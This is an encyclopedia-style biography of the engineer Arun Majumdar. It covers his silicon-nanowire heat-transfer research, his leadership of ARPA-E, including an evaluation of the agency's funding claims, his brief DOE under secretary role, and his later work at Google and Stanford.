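# Arun Majumdar: engineer, founding director of ARPA-E and first dean of Stanford's Doerr School of Sustainability

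## How did a heat-transfer engineer come to lead energy research at Berkeley Lab?

Arun Majumdar (Arunava in full) is a mechanical engineer who became known for studying how heat moves through very small structures. He later ran energy work at a national laboratory, a federal agency, Google and Stanford University. He was born in Calcutta in the 1960s and moved to the United States as a graduate student in 1985. Most of the dates below come from his Stanford profile and, for his early posts, from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) staff page *Arun Majumdar*.

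| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–92 | Faculty member, Arizona State University |
| 1992–96 | Faculty member, University of California, Santa Barbara |
| 1997–2009 | Professor of mechanical engineering, University of California, Berkeley |
| 2007–09 | Division director, Berkeley Lab; associate laboratory director in 2009 |
| 2009–12 | Founding director, Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E); acting under secretary of energy, 2011–12 |
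| From 2012 | Vice president for energy, Google |
| After Google | Professor, Stanford University; for a time director of its Precourt Institute for Energy |
| Since 2022 | First dean, Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability |

Majumdar earned his first degree, in mechanical engineering, from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 1985 and won the institute's Silver Medal. At Berkeley he earned a master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1989, working in the laboratory of Chang-Lin Tien, a heat-transfer specialist who became the campus's chancellor a year later. According to Berkeley Lab, Majumdar joined the Arizona State faculty in the year of his doctorate. Some short biographies omit Arizona State, and the host of the Columbia Energy Exchange podcast episode *Getting Educated on a Clean Energy Future* told him that he had started in the private sector, which Berkeley Lab's dates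 make unlikely. After returning to Berkeley, he was vice chair of mechanical engineering from 1999 to 2002, according to IIT Bombay's alumni page *Dr. Arunava Majumdar*.

On the podcast, Majumdar said that growing up in India shaped his view of energy. Coal-burning steam engines pulled the trains, and it was too hot to shut the windows, so passengers arrived black with dust after a day and a half. His mother cooked on a coal stove and later on bottled gas, which was cleaner but rationed. Rice, wheat, sugar and cooking oil were also rationed until the new crops and methods of the Green Revolution made the country self-sufficient in food. He concludes that technology can end a shortage, and that a change of energy supply will fail if it does not improve people's lives.

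### Heat in very small structures

Engineers ordinarily calculate the flow of heat through a solid with Fourier's law, which is two centuries old:

q = −k (dT/dx)

Here q is the heat crossing each square metre every second, and dT/dx is how steeply the temperature changes with distance. The minus sign is there because heat runs from hot to cold. Under this law, the thermal conductivity, k, is a fixed property of the material, so a slab of silicon has the same k whether it is a metre or a millimetre thick.

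In a solid such as silicon, phonons carry most of the heat. A phonon is a packet of atomic vibration, and for many purposes a crowd of phonons behaves like a gas of particles. The theory of gases then gives the conductivity:

k = (1/3) C v Λ

C is the heat capacity per unit volume, v is the phonons' speed, and Λ (lambda) is their mean free path, the average distance a phonon travels between collisions. Fourier's law works when a phonon collides many times on its way across an object, because those collisions give every small region its own temperature. In a film or wire thinner than Λ, a phonon can cross from one surface to the other without hitting anything. The region in between then has no proper local temperature, and the surfaces limit how far phonons travel, so conductivity depends on the particular piece of silicon as well as on the material.

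Majumdar explained to lay readers in the business magazine siliconindia that "heat moving through a solid has the same wave-particle duality as light". Theorists had expected this since Einstein, he said, but nobody had been able to build structures small enough to exploit it.

One way to exploit it is in a thermoelectric material, a solid that turns a temperature difference directly into electricity. Engineers rate such materials by a figure of merit called ZT:

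ZT = S²σT / k

S is the Seebeck coefficient, the voltage the material produces for each degree of temperature difference. σ (sigma) is its electrical conductivity and T its absolute temperature, in kelvins. A high ZT requires a solid that conducts electricity well and heat poorly, which is hard to achieve because a change that improves one quantity usually worsens another. Ordinary silicon has a very low ZT. *Low-Cost, High-Reliability Thermoelectrics for Waste Heat Conversion* (Prasher, Rapp and Zeng, 2024) gives its thermal conductivity as 145 watts per metre-kelvin and its room-temperature ZT as about 0.01.

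In silicon, electrons travel less than 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre) between collisions, while phonons travel about 100, according to *Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance in Rough Silicon Nanowires*, a conference abstract from the Berkeley group (Chen, Hochbaum and colleagues, 2008). A wire with a width between those two lengths should therefore obstruct heat but let current through.

### The nanowire experiments

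The group tested the idea by placing a single wire between two tiny suspended pads, warming one and measuring how much heat reached the other. Deyu Li, then one of Majumdar's doctoral students, led the first measurements, published in 2003. Li used smooth, vapour-grown silicon wires 115, 56, 37 and 22 nanometres in diameter, at temperatures from 25 to 325 kelvins. Thinner wires conducted less heat. Standard theory could broadly explain this. If every phonon that strikes the wire's wall leaves in a random direction, its mean free path cannot be much longer than the wire's width.

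The wires that made news were rough silicon ones, which Majumdar, the chemist Peidong Yang and six co-authors described in *Nature* in January 2008. According to Berkeley Lab, the team dipped a silicon wafer in a solution containing silver ions, which ate into the surface and left an array of upright wires with very uneven sides. Wires about 50 nanometres across had roughly a hundredth of bulk silicon's thermal conductivity, or between 1 and 2 watts per metre-kelvin, while their electrical behaviour hardly changed. Their ZT at room temperature was 0.6.

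This was odd under the gas formula. If the mean free path starts at 100 nanometres, walls that cap it at 50 nanometres should cut the conductivity by a factor of two or three. With C and v unchanged, a hundredfold cut requires a mean free path of 1 nanometre, about two repeats of the crystal lattice, in a wire 50 nanometres wide. Electron microscope images showed that the wire was a single crystal along its whole length, so internal grain boundaries were not an obvious cause. Majumdar said the rough surfaces were "definitely playing a role" but admitted that "we don't fully understand the physics".

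The effect itself seems secure, although theorists explained it only later. Muttalib (2017), in *Suppressing phonon transport in nanowires*, notes that near room temperature the rough wires conduct almost ten times less heat than even the lowest prediction of the standard theory, and proposes a simple model of how phonons interact with an uneven surface. *Nanowires for heat conversion* (2021), a review, describes another model, in which roughness adds to the diffuse scattering of phonons, and reports that it fits measurements on silicon, germanium and gallium arsenide.

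What a ZT of 0.6 is worth can be worked out from the standard formula for the best efficiency of a thermoelectric generator:

efficiency = (1 − T_c/T_h) × [√(1 + ZT) − 1] / [√(1 + ZT) + T_c/T_h]

T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides. The first bracket is the Carnot limit, the maximum efficiency of any device that turns heat into work. With a hot side at 400 kelvins (127°C) and a cold side at 300 kelvins (27°C), the Carnot limit is 25%. This example also assumes that ZT is constant between the two temperatures.

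- With ZT at 0.01, as in ordinary silicon, the second factor is 0.0028, and about 0.07% of the heat becomes electricity.
- With ZT at 0.6, the second factor is 0.131, and about 3.3% becomes electricity.

That is a more than fortyfold gain, but it still leaves nearly 97% of the heat unused. Even a ZT of 1, which was the field's goal, would raise the yield only to 4.8%. The 0.6 is also uncertain. Prasher and colleagues point out that the 2008 team measured the Seebeck coefficient and the electrical conductivity on different wires, which it assumed were alike, and took no measurements above room temperature. Using the 0.6 up to 400 kelvin, as the example does, is therefore an extrapolation.

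### What became of the nanowires

The world's power stations and other heat engines release about 15 trillion watts of heat. In 2008, Berkeley Lab proposed recovering some of it from turbines and car exhausts, and suggested phone-charging jackets as a smaller application.

A company, Alphabet Energy of Hayward, California, quickly followed. It began in 2009 with nanotechnology licensed from Berkeley Lab, according to R&D World. Its founders included Yang and Matthew Scullin, who became chief executive. *Berkeley Lab Technology Spawns Successful Start-up Companies*, an article on the website of the investor Claremont Creek Ventures, credits the invention to Yang and others in his laboratory and puts the seed funding at $1 million. But the company's core product, a module called the PowerCard, used two other materials. One was tetrahedrite, which researchers at Michigan State University had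 turned into a thermoelectric, as the radio station WFDD reported. The other was magnesium silicide stannide, according to *Alphabet Energy Demonstrates Best-in-Class Thermoelectric Performance & Scalability with PowerCard Product*, a company release carried by Fierce Sensors.

With a $2 million grant from the California Energy Commission, Berkeley Lab researchers Vi Rapp and Ravi Prasher teamed up with Alphabet to develop a new version of the nanowires for industrial waste heat. A group at Stanford made the wires, which were thin and porous and consisted of silicon crystallites about 4 nanometres across. Yang, Huh and colleagues published the single-wire measurements in *High thermoelectric figure of merit of porous Si nanowires from 300 to 700 K* (2021). This time the team measured all three quantities that determine ZT on the same wire. At 700 kelvins (427°C), ZT reached 0.71, more than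 18 times the value for bulk silicon.

A generator needs millions of wires side by side, and in such arrays the figure dropped to 0.24. Prasher and colleagues describe the usual causes. The tips of long wires clump together, leaving less area for electrical contact, and hours of etching strip out the dopants, the added impurities that let silicon carry current. Wires filled only 15% of the area in the finished arrays, half of what the project had aimed for, and the team attributed the shortfall to the lithography tool available on campus.

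With the hot side at 700 kelvins and the cold side at 300, a constant ZT of 0.71 would give an efficiency of about 10%, which was the project's target. A constant ZT of 0.24 would give only about 4%, no better than the 4 to 5% that Prasher and colleagues quote for existing thermoelectrics, though those work only at lower temperatures. Both figures overstate the wires' efficiency, because ZT falls as the wires cool.

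The prototype produced just over 0.4 milliwatts with a temperature difference of 100°C, about four times as much as a common commercial generator under similar conditions, and more than 30 milliwatts with its hot side at 700 kelvins. The team expected about 30 such devices in series to yield a watt. Majumdar had once suggested to siliconindia that nanoscale physics might produce a generator or battery the size of a cigarette-lighter cartridge that could run a laptop for a year. A laptop draws roughly a thousand times what the prototype delivered. The physics of the nanowires is well confirmed, but as of the 2024 report the cost of integration, processing and heat exchangers was still a subject for future research, so no industry has developed around them.

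### Cantilevers and the academies

Majumdar's laboratory also worked on the mechanics of biological molecules. Its best-known device was a microcantilever, a strip like a microscopic diving board with antibodies fixed to one side. When the protein that the antibodies recognise sticks to them, forces between the crowded molecules bend the strip, and a laser beam bounced off it detects the bend. In *Bioassay of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) using microcantilevers*, Wu, Datar and colleagues (2001) used the device to detect a protein that doctors measure when they screen for prostate cancer. It detected concentrations as low as 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, even with other human proteins present at five million times that level. It needed no fluorescent or radioactive label, whereas the standard test took several steps, each with its own reagent. But the protein took hours to build up on the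 strip, according to Science News' *Detecting cancer risk with a chip*.

The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2005 "for contributions to nanoscale thermal engineering and molecular nanomechanics", a citation that covers both lines of work. The National Academy of Sciences (2020) named him among 120 new members in April 2020. He has also influenced the field through his students. Stanford University lists 87 former members of his laboratory, and more than 35 of them, including Deyu Li, hold professorships.

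### Berkeley Lab

Berkeley Lab is one of the national laboratories owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE), which also funds energy research and oversees the country's nuclear weapons sites. Universities or companies run most of these laboratories under contract. The University of California manages Berkeley Lab for DOE's Office of Science, and the lab's research is unclassified. Professors at the Berkeley campus often hold a second appointment at the lab, as Majumdar and Yang both did.

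In 2007 Majumdar became director of the laboratory's Environmental Energy Technologies Division. The *Nature* paper on rough nanowires came out only in January 2008, so its fame cannot have won him the job. He already had long-standing ties to DOE. Its Basic Energy Sciences programme had helped fund the cantilever work and was funding the nanowire work, and he had sat on the programme's advisory councils since 1998. He had also directed Berkeley's institute for nanoscience since 2005, which gave him some experience running research outside his own group. The laboratory's director at the time was Steven Chu, a Nobel-winning physicist who left in January 2009 to become Secretary of Energy.

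The division studied much more than heat transfer, including energy-efficient buildings, indoor air, atmospheric science and energy use. In February 2009 Majumdar became associate laboratory director for energy and environmental sciences, a broader post. Some biographies list him as deputy director of the laboratory, but Berkeley Lab and Stanford both give his title as associate laboratory director.

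Berkeley Lab credits Majumdar with helping to set up two international partnerships during these years. One, with Tsinghua University in Beijing, aimed to develop and apply ways to make buildings use less energy. The other, the Berkeley-India Joint Leadership on Energy and the Environment, brought Berkeley researchers together with American and Indian institutions to cut greenhouse gas emissions without slowing economic growth. In September 2009 the laboratory described the partnerships' aims but reported no energy savings. That month the White House announced that it would nominate Majumdar as the first director of ARPA-E, and the laboratory arranged for his colleague Ashok Gadgil to run the division in the interim.

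## What did he build at ARPA-E, and why did he leave Washington?

ARPA-E pays for energy research that is too applied for DOE's basic-science office and too risky for private investors. The idea came from a 2005 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report, which Steven Chu helped write, recommended that DOE have an equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that has paid for ambitious military research since 1958. Congress authorised the new agency in August 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2009), but gave it no money until the economic stimulus law of 2009 provided $400 million.

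Two months after the money arrived, ARPA-E invited proposals on any energy technology. It received about 3,500, according to IEEE Spectrum, when it had only a handful of employees and no director. Volunteer reviewers from government, industry, national laboratories and universities cut them to about 200, which angered many of the researchers they turned down. *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives totals of 3,700 applications and 36 winners, or about 1%.

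The Senate probably confirmed Majumdar on the evening of 21 October 2009. Guinnessy (2009), in *Two more science appointees confirmed*, gave that date for the vote, and the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Three More Policymakers Approved* (2009) is time-stamped the next morning but uses the word "tonight". Berkeley Lab's *Majumdar Confirmed as First Head of DOE's ARPA-E* (2009) implies 27 October instead. ARPA-E announced its first awards on 26 October, so on either date the volunteers had screened the applications before he took office. The programmes he can claim as his own came from the three later calls.

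| Call for proposals | Subjects | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Any energy technology | 36 | $150 million |
| December 2009 | Vehicle batteries, carbon capture, fuels made by microbes | 38 | $113 million |
| March 2010 | Grid storage, cooling of buildings, power electronics | 42 | $94 million |
| April 2011 | Heat storage, grid control, oil-producing plants, substitutes for rare earths, solar electronics | 60 | $156 million |

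Five late additions in 2010 brought the total to 181 projects and $521.7 million. By the time Majumdar left, the agency had 12 programme areas, counting the open call as one.

### How ARPA-E chose projects and dropped them

The agency had fewer than 30 federal employees in 2012, and eight of them were programme directors, mostly scientists and engineers on three-year terms. A new programme director's first task was to find a gap in energy research and design a programme to fill it. The director read, consulted other DOE offices, held a workshop with outside experts and defended the plan to colleagues. GAO found that the process, from hiring the director to selecting projects to fund, took six to eight months.

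Applicants first sent a paper of five to seven pages. ARPA-E encouraged some of them to submit a full application, which outside experts scored on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team and the management plan. Applicants could then answer the reviewers' criticisms before a three-person panel made its recommendations. A programme director could still pass over a high-scoring proposal to get a wider spread of approaches, or cut a project down to its riskiest part. One team asked for nearly $5 million to demonstrate a grid-storage device at almost full scale but got $750,000 for small-scale tests, because officials thought private investors could pay for the rest.

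ARPA-E and each research team negotiated technical milestones before signing a contract. Programme directors then reviewed progress every quarter and visited the laboratories. Majumdar said in Scientific American's *In Search of the Best (Energy) Ideas* that when a team missed its milestones by a wide margin, the agency's own scientists spent five or six months trying to rescue the work, and he read papers himself to look for ideas. If that failed, ARPA-E cancelled the project and moved the money to one that was doing better. He expected some cancellations. If every project worked, he said, "we're not doing our job", because private companies could have funded such safe research.

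### Batteries, oil-producing plants and power electronics

ARPA-E's December 2009 call for proposals included BEEST (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation), a program to develop batteries that would take electric cars 300 to 500 miles on a charge, up from 20 to 100 at the time. DOE's vehicle office was already improving lithium-ion cells, so ARPA-E looked for chemistries with little support elsewhere, such as lithium-air and lithium-sulphur. It funded ten projects. The director in charge deliberately chose projects with different levels of risk, giving smaller awards to designs that could store far more energy but would probably fail.

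PETRO (Plants Engineered to Replace Oil) followed in 2011, also with ten projects. Making fuel from crops usually means growing a plant, breaking it down and converting the product. PETRO teams tried to alter the plant's chemistry so it would yield more fuel per acre and need less processing. One of Majumdar's examples was a loblolly pine engineered to produce oil.

The power electronics programme, ADEPT, dealt with equipment that changes the voltage or form of an electric current. Majumdar told senators that the average American grid transformer was 42 years old and not very different from a design of the 1890s. The standard transformer equation shows why he thought it could shrink:

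V = 4.44 f N A B

V is the voltage across a winding, f the frequency of the current, N the number of turns of wire, A the cross-section of the iron core and B the strongest magnetic field the core can carry. With V and B fixed, a higher frequency allows fewer turns, a thinner core or both. The American grid runs at 60 cycles a second. At 6,000 cycles, N × A could in principle be a hundred times smaller, although heat losses and insulation reduce the saving. Such high frequencies require transistors that switch high voltages very quickly, which silicon does poorly and silicon carbide does better. ADEPT's 14 projects included work on transistors for more than 13,000 volts and on better magnetic parts, a subject the programme director had found almost nobody was funding. Majumdar predicted that a 10,000-pound transformer would one day weigh 100 pounds.

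### The $200 million claim

In December 2011 Majumdar told a Senate committee that 11 ARPA-E projects had received $40 million from the agency and had gone on to attract more than $200 million from private investors, five times the public money. The arithmetic is right. A Republican staff report attached to Broun (2012), in *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, lists the 11, and their awards add up to $42.6 million and their later investment to $217.4 million. (The report's own total for the awards, $37.6 million, leaves out Stanford University's $5 million.)

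But the 11 were on the list because they had raised money. Chu announced six of them in a February 2011 speech, and Vice President Biden announced the other five that August, as examples of successful fundraising. GAO counted all 121 projects from the first three calls and found that 18 had raised $318 million after their awards. The 121 projects cost about $366 million, so the whole group raised about 87 cents of private money for each public dollar.

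It is also hard to say how much of the investment ARPA-E caused. According to the staff report, ten of the 11 had private backing before their awards, totaling $78.5 million. That figure is slightly too high, because it includes $10 million that the battery company 24M received on the day of its award, which the report also counts as later investment. But an investor in 24M told GAO that his firm would not have been confident enough to back the project without ARPA-E. Economists call this a certification effect, in which investors who cannot judge a technology themselves take the government's choice as a sign of quality. Such investment comes before the research, so it cannot be evidence that the research worked.

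Six of the 11 awards also date from 26 October 2009. Majumdar's staff managed those projects, but he had not built the process used to pick them.

One of the six was Envia, a California battery company. It had raised $3.2 million before ARPA-E gave it $4 million, and it raised $17 million afterwards. In early 2012 it announced a lithium-ion cell that stored much more energy for its weight than those on the market. That March, Majumdar cited Envia as a success and noted that its milestones had covered both energy density and how many times the battery could be recharged. The following year the journalist Steve LeVine reported in Quartz that Envia could not reproduce the promised performance for General Motors, one of its investors, and that the carmaker had ended their agreement. Envia was still a success by the measure Majumdar had used in the Senate, because it had raised more than four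 private dollars for each public one.

### Would private investors have paid anyway?

Republicans on the House science committee suspected that ARPA-E was paying for work that companies would have done without it, and asked GAO to find out. The auditors interviewed six venture capital firms, 13 award winners and 18 companies that had private backing before their awards. They also interviewed 22 of the 33 applicants that ARPA-E had judged good enough to fund but had no money for, whose experience came closest to showing what would have happened without an award.

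GAO concluded that private investors alone could not have funded most of the projects. Venture capital firms generally wanted a product within three years, while 12 of the 13 winners expected to need at least that long. Ten of the 13 said that without ARPA-E they would have dropped the project or taken more than a decade to reach a product. Only two of the 22 unfunded applicants later found venture capital for very similar work.

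That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the 22 never sought other funding, 13 applied to government or non-profit sources, and only five approached private investors. If the two that found venture capital were among those five, as seems likely, investors backed 40% of the projects they were offered. Five cases are too few to prove much either way, and the other applicants may have avoided investors because they expected a refusal.

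The technical evidence is more persuasive. GAO found that 91 of the 121 projects rested on ideas that nobody had yet demonstrated in a laboratory, and investors said they generally avoided such projects. The Republican staff pointed to the other 30, which were further along, and quoted companies that had told GAO or ARPA-E they would have gone ahead without an award, only more slowly. Five of the 18 companies with earlier backing were using their awards to speed up existing work. An ARPA-E programme director defended one such award, saying it would cut the time to market from six years to one.

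Majumdar testified when a House subcommittee discussed these findings on 24 January 2012. Paul Broun, the Georgia Republican who chaired it, accepted that many of the projects were what Congress had intended but asked whether taxpayers should pay merely to accelerate private work. He also raised an inspector general's finding that one company had charged ARPA-E for meetings with bankers and a fee to appear on local television. The agency had at first defended such spending, then sent the subcommittee a revised policy the day before the hearing. Broun found that the new version did not address these expenses. ARPA-E accepted GAO's recommendations on duplication, which included asking applicants for letters from investors explaining why they would not fund the work.

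### What the later evaluations found

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covered the agency's first six years. A committee examined internal data, interviewed staff, wrote case studies and compared ARPA-E's output with that of other DOE offices. About half of the projects had published research in peer-reviewed journals, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. The committee found no sign that the agency was failing and advised Congress against reforming it. It approved of the freedom given to programme directors because projects chosen with their discretion did at least as well as those a stricter process would have selected.

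This is a favourable verdict on how ARPA-E worked, but it reveals little about the agency's effect on the energy system. New energy technologies usually take decades to spread, and the committee had only about three years of completed projects to study. It said that no one could yet measure progress towards the goals in the law, such as lower oil imports and emissions, and urged the agency to follow its projects for at least ten years after their funding ended.

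*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) covered a longer period and had a proper comparison group. It followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in fiscal 2010, including winners from the first call, and compared them with more than 1,200 other young American clean-technology companies. The statistical model adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

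- The ARPA-E companies went on to file about twice as many successful patent applications as similar firms. In a closely matched sample, the plausible range ran from 1.5 to 3.2 times as many.
- They were not measurably better at raising venture capital, surviving or being bought or listed on a stock exchange. For venture capital the range ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount raised by similar firms, so the study could have missed a large benefit.
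- They did much better than applicants that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged. Those companies raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of ordinary clean-technology firms.

ARPA-E tried to pick the best proposals, so the winners might have done better than the rejected applicants even without its money. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether the money or the selection explained the difference. The patent result has the same weakness, and programme directors may also have pushed companies to file, since ARPA-E liked to advertise its patents. Whether the agency helped companies to invent or was good at finding inventive ones, those companies did not get products to market more often than their competitors.

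In 2017, after Majumdar had left, the Trump administration proposed abolishing ARPA-E, arguing that private investors would take over. *ARPA-E* (2017), a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, examined early-stage investment in clean energy and concluded that they would not. Congress kept the agency. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked instead to cut its budget from $460 million to $200 million, which would have left it with less than the $275 million it received in Majumdar's last year.

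### Acting under secretary

In March 2011 Majumdar also became DOE's acting under secretary of energy. The department had been without a confirmed under secretary since Kristina Johnson left the previous autumn, and her first stand-in, Cathy Zoi, had now resigned too. Majumdar oversaw the offices for energy efficiency and renewable energy, fossil energy, nuclear energy and electricity. He continued to run ARPA-E, which he still called his "real job".

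In the new post, he mainly tried to make these offices work together. His model was SunShot, the solar programme that DOE began in 2011, in which ARPA-E, the Office of Science, the renewable energy office and several national laboratories worked toward a single target. Majumdar gave that target as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour by the end of the decade, and GAO gave it as a cost of $1 per watt, which is roughly equivalent. A watt of solar capacity in a fairly sunny place produces about 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year. If financing and upkeep cost 9 cents a year per dollar of construction cost, a plant built for $1 per watt produces electricity at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

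DOE announced in September 2017 that large solar farms had reached 6 cents without subsidy, meeting SunShot's formal 2020 target three years early. Rooftop systems had not yet reached their targets. It is unclear how much SunShot contributed to the fall in cost, because solar panels were already getting cheaper quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders pointed out in December 2011 that their cost had dropped 30% in two years.

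Majumdar then set up similar "technology teams" for batteries and electric vehicles, carbon capture and the electric grid. Each brought together senior managers from across DOE to look for duplicated work and subjects that nobody was funding. The battery team's goal was electric driving at a penny a mile by 2020, which he equated with a battery price of about $125 per kilowatt-hour. GAO described DOE's coordination efforts but could not judge how well they worked.

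### The nomination and the resignation

President Obama nominated Majumdar to hold the under secretary post permanently on 30 November 2011. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee held a friendly 47-minute hearing on 8 December (published as *Majumdar Nomination*, 2012). Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the committee's senior Republican, said she hoped the Senate would confirm him and wondered aloud when he slept.

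The chairman, Jeff Bingaman, first asked about Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that had gone bankrupt that September after DOE guaranteed a $535 million loan. He wanted to know whether Majumdar had been responsible for the loan, either at ARPA-E or as acting under secretary. "I had no role," Majumdar replied. DOE's organisation chart supports him, since the loan office reported directly to the secretary. So do the dates, because the department guaranteed the loan in September 2009, before he joined.

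He was less definite on policy. Ron Wyden of Oregon asked how much natural gas exports could raise American prices before DOE stopped approving new exports, and Majumdar promised a market analysis without naming a figure. John Barrasso of Wyoming asked whether new pollution rules would close enough coal plants to cause blackouts. Majumdar said a DOE study had found enough generating capacity overall, but acknowledged that it had not examined individual utilities' plans.

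The committee approved him unanimously, according to a floor speech in Vote Smart's *Surface Transportation Act*. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, then placed a hold on the nomination, a step that lets a single senator delay a vote of the full Senate. Fletcher (2012) reported in *DOE Acting Under Secretary of Energy Arun Majumdar Resigns* that Paul was concerned about DOE's actions over the future of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a uranium enrichment plant in his state.

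On 9 May 2012, with the hold still in place, Chu told DOE staff that Majumdar would leave in June. Majumdar said he was leaving because of his family. His wife and two daughters had stayed in California, and for two and a half years he had spent two or three weeks at a time in Washington before flying home for a weekend. He wrote that the separation had been very hard on his wife and that "given the current acute situation" his family now came first. Fletcher mentions the hold but does not connect it with the resignation.

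David Sandalow, DOE's assistant secretary for policy, took over as acting under secretary that week. The president withdrew the nomination on 15 May (The White House, *Presidential Nominations and Withdrawal Sent to the Senate*, 2012). Eric Toone, ARPA-E's deputy director for technology, was to lead the agency from 9 June.

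## What did he do at Google, and what has he advised on electricity for AI?

Majumdar joined Google six months after leaving DOE. Stepka (2012) announced the appointment on 17 December in *An energetic welcome to Arun Majumdar*, writing that Majumdar would run the energy projects of Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, and advise Google on its wider energy strategy. A year earlier, Google had closed its programme to make renewable electricity cheaper than coal.

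Little is known about what his team did. In June 2014 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Majumdar led a Google group called Energy Access, which was in the early stages of building software and hardware to manage power lines. Greentech Media's *What is Google plotting for the smart grid?* adds that the team had advertised for power electronics engineers under the heading "Bottom Up Grid", and that Google declined to comment. An analyst there guessed that the team was working on forecasting tools and control of small local generators. Steven Chu, quoted in EU-Digest's *Google plans a deeper push into the $363.7 billion U.S. power-sales market* (2014), thought that utilities were leaving a gap and that Google saw "a huge market opportunity" in it.

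Stanford (2022) later described the team's purpose as creating technologies and businesses where data, computing and the grid meet, but named no product. The name Energy Access may also reflect an interest in regions without reliable power. The American Ceramic Society reported that Majumdar discussed such regions in a lecture at Oak Ridge National Laboratory during these years, and suggested that the right solutions for them might not be the ones Americans use.

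He stayed at Google for about a year and a half (Ferris, 2020, *The next DOE secretary?*) and moved to Stanford in 2014. His group's only project with a public result is a prize competition.

### The Little Box Challenge

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which flows one way, while the grid carries alternating current, which reverses many times a second. An inverter converts direct current into alternating current. Its transistors switch the direct current on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern whose average rises and falls like the grid's voltage. Coils and capacitors then smooth out the switching. In a household inverter of the early 2010s, these parts and the metal that cooled them filled a box about the size of a picnic cooler.

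Faster switching allows a smaller coil. While a voltage V is across a coil for a time t, the current through it changes by

ΔI = V t / L

where L is the coil's inductance, which for a given current largely determines its size. If the transistors switch ten times as often, t falls to a tenth, and a coil with a tenth of the inductance keeps the current just as smooth.

The obstacle is heat. A transistor takes a moment to turn on or off, and during that moment it has both a high voltage across it and a large current through it. The heat this produces is roughly

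P = ½ V I t_s f

where I is the current, t_s the time the transistor spends turning on and off in each cycle, and f the number of cycles per second. Silicon transistors that can withstand high voltages are slow, so raising f soon overheats them.

Wide-bandgap semiconductors, such as gallium nitride and silicon carbide, reduce t_s. The bandgap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon and 3.4 in gallium nitride. A material with a wide bandgap withstands a much stronger electric field before it breaks down, so a thinner layer can block the same voltage. The resulting transistor has less resistance and less charge to move each time it switches. Majumdar had already funded work on such devices through ARPA-E's power electronics programme.

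Faster switching does not shrink the part of the box that stores energy. A solar panel delivers steady power, but a household connection takes it in pulses, 120 a second on the American grid, so the inverter has to store energy between pulses. The amount is the power divided by the product of 2π and the grid frequency, or about 5.3 joules for 2 kilowatts at 60 cycles a second. It does not depend on what the transistors are made of. Contestants therefore needed a cleverer way to store energy as well as better transistors.

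Google and the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, opened the competition in July 2014, around the time Majumdar left. They offered $1 million for an inverter with a power density above 50 watts per cubic inch that also met limits on efficiency, electrical noise and temperature. At 2 kilowatts, the inverter had to be smaller than 40 cubic inches. Koningstein (2016) reports in *And the winner of the $1 Million Little Box Challenge is* that more than 2,000 teams registered and over 80 submitted proposals that qualified for review. Eighteen finalists took their inverters to DOE's National Renewable Energy Laboratory in October 2015. Three, from the Belgian company CE+T Power, Schneider Electric and Virginia Tech, met the specifications and survived 100 hours of testing.

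Google announced that CE+T Power had won on 1 March 2016, at ARPA-E's annual summit, well over a year after Majumdar had gone to Stanford. The winning inverter used gallium nitride transistors, occupied 14 cubic inches and reached 143 watts per cubic inch, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Belgian team wins $1m Little Box Challenge*. That was nearly three times the required density and about ten times that of commercial products. Koningstein admitted that some people at Google had doubted the original target was possible.

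On the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange in 2024, Majumdar said the competition "came from my group" and aimed to bring down the cost of wide-bandgap electronics. But the published requirements covered size and performance, and the winner was the smallest of the three inverters that passed. The contest showed that a very compact inverter could work, but not that anyone could make one cheaply. The 100-hour test was also short for equipment that has to last for years.

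### Envoy, adviser and the 10-10-10 proposal

The U.S. Department of State (2014) named Majumdar one of four science envoys in December 2014, with terms starting in January 2015. Envoys travel as private citizens and report what they learn to the White House and the State Department. His region was Poland and the Baltic states. He spent a week in Poland in February 2015, and in November he visited Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to discuss energy efficiency, energy security and joint research.

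He was also vice chair of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), a group of outside experts, under Ernest Moniz, Chu's successor as energy secretary. John Deutch, an MIT chemist and former CIA director, chaired the board. Majumdar was due to report at its September 2016 meeting on task forces about the national laboratories and about uses for carbon dioxide.

Around that time, he and Deutch wrote an article with George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, and Norman Augustine, who had chaired the 2005 National Academies committee that proposed ARPA-E. They proposed a new way to pay for energy technology after the stage that ARPA-E funds. They estimated that taking a promising technology from the laboratory to commercial use costs about $1 billion and takes ten years. Venture capital firms rarely have that much money or patience, and lenders want proof that a plant works before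 they finance one.

Their answer was the "10-10-10" mechanism, in which ten companies would each contribute $10 million a year for ten years, for a total of $1 billion. Stanford's *Energy Security and Expanding the Clean Energy Economy* (2016), a brief based on Majumdar's research, sets out the terms. The companies would choose a board and a chief executive to run the programme. Each would own the resulting intellectual property and decide for itself whether to use it. The group would add to government research rather than replace it. American Security Project's *Private-Sector Must Push for Energy Innovation* reports that the article recommended covering at least ten sectors. With one group per sector, ten sectors would cost companies $10 billion.

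Each company gets the results of $1 billion of work for $100 million, but nine other companies, some of them probably competitors, get the same results. A company might do better to stay out and buy the technology once it works. The brief does not address this problem.

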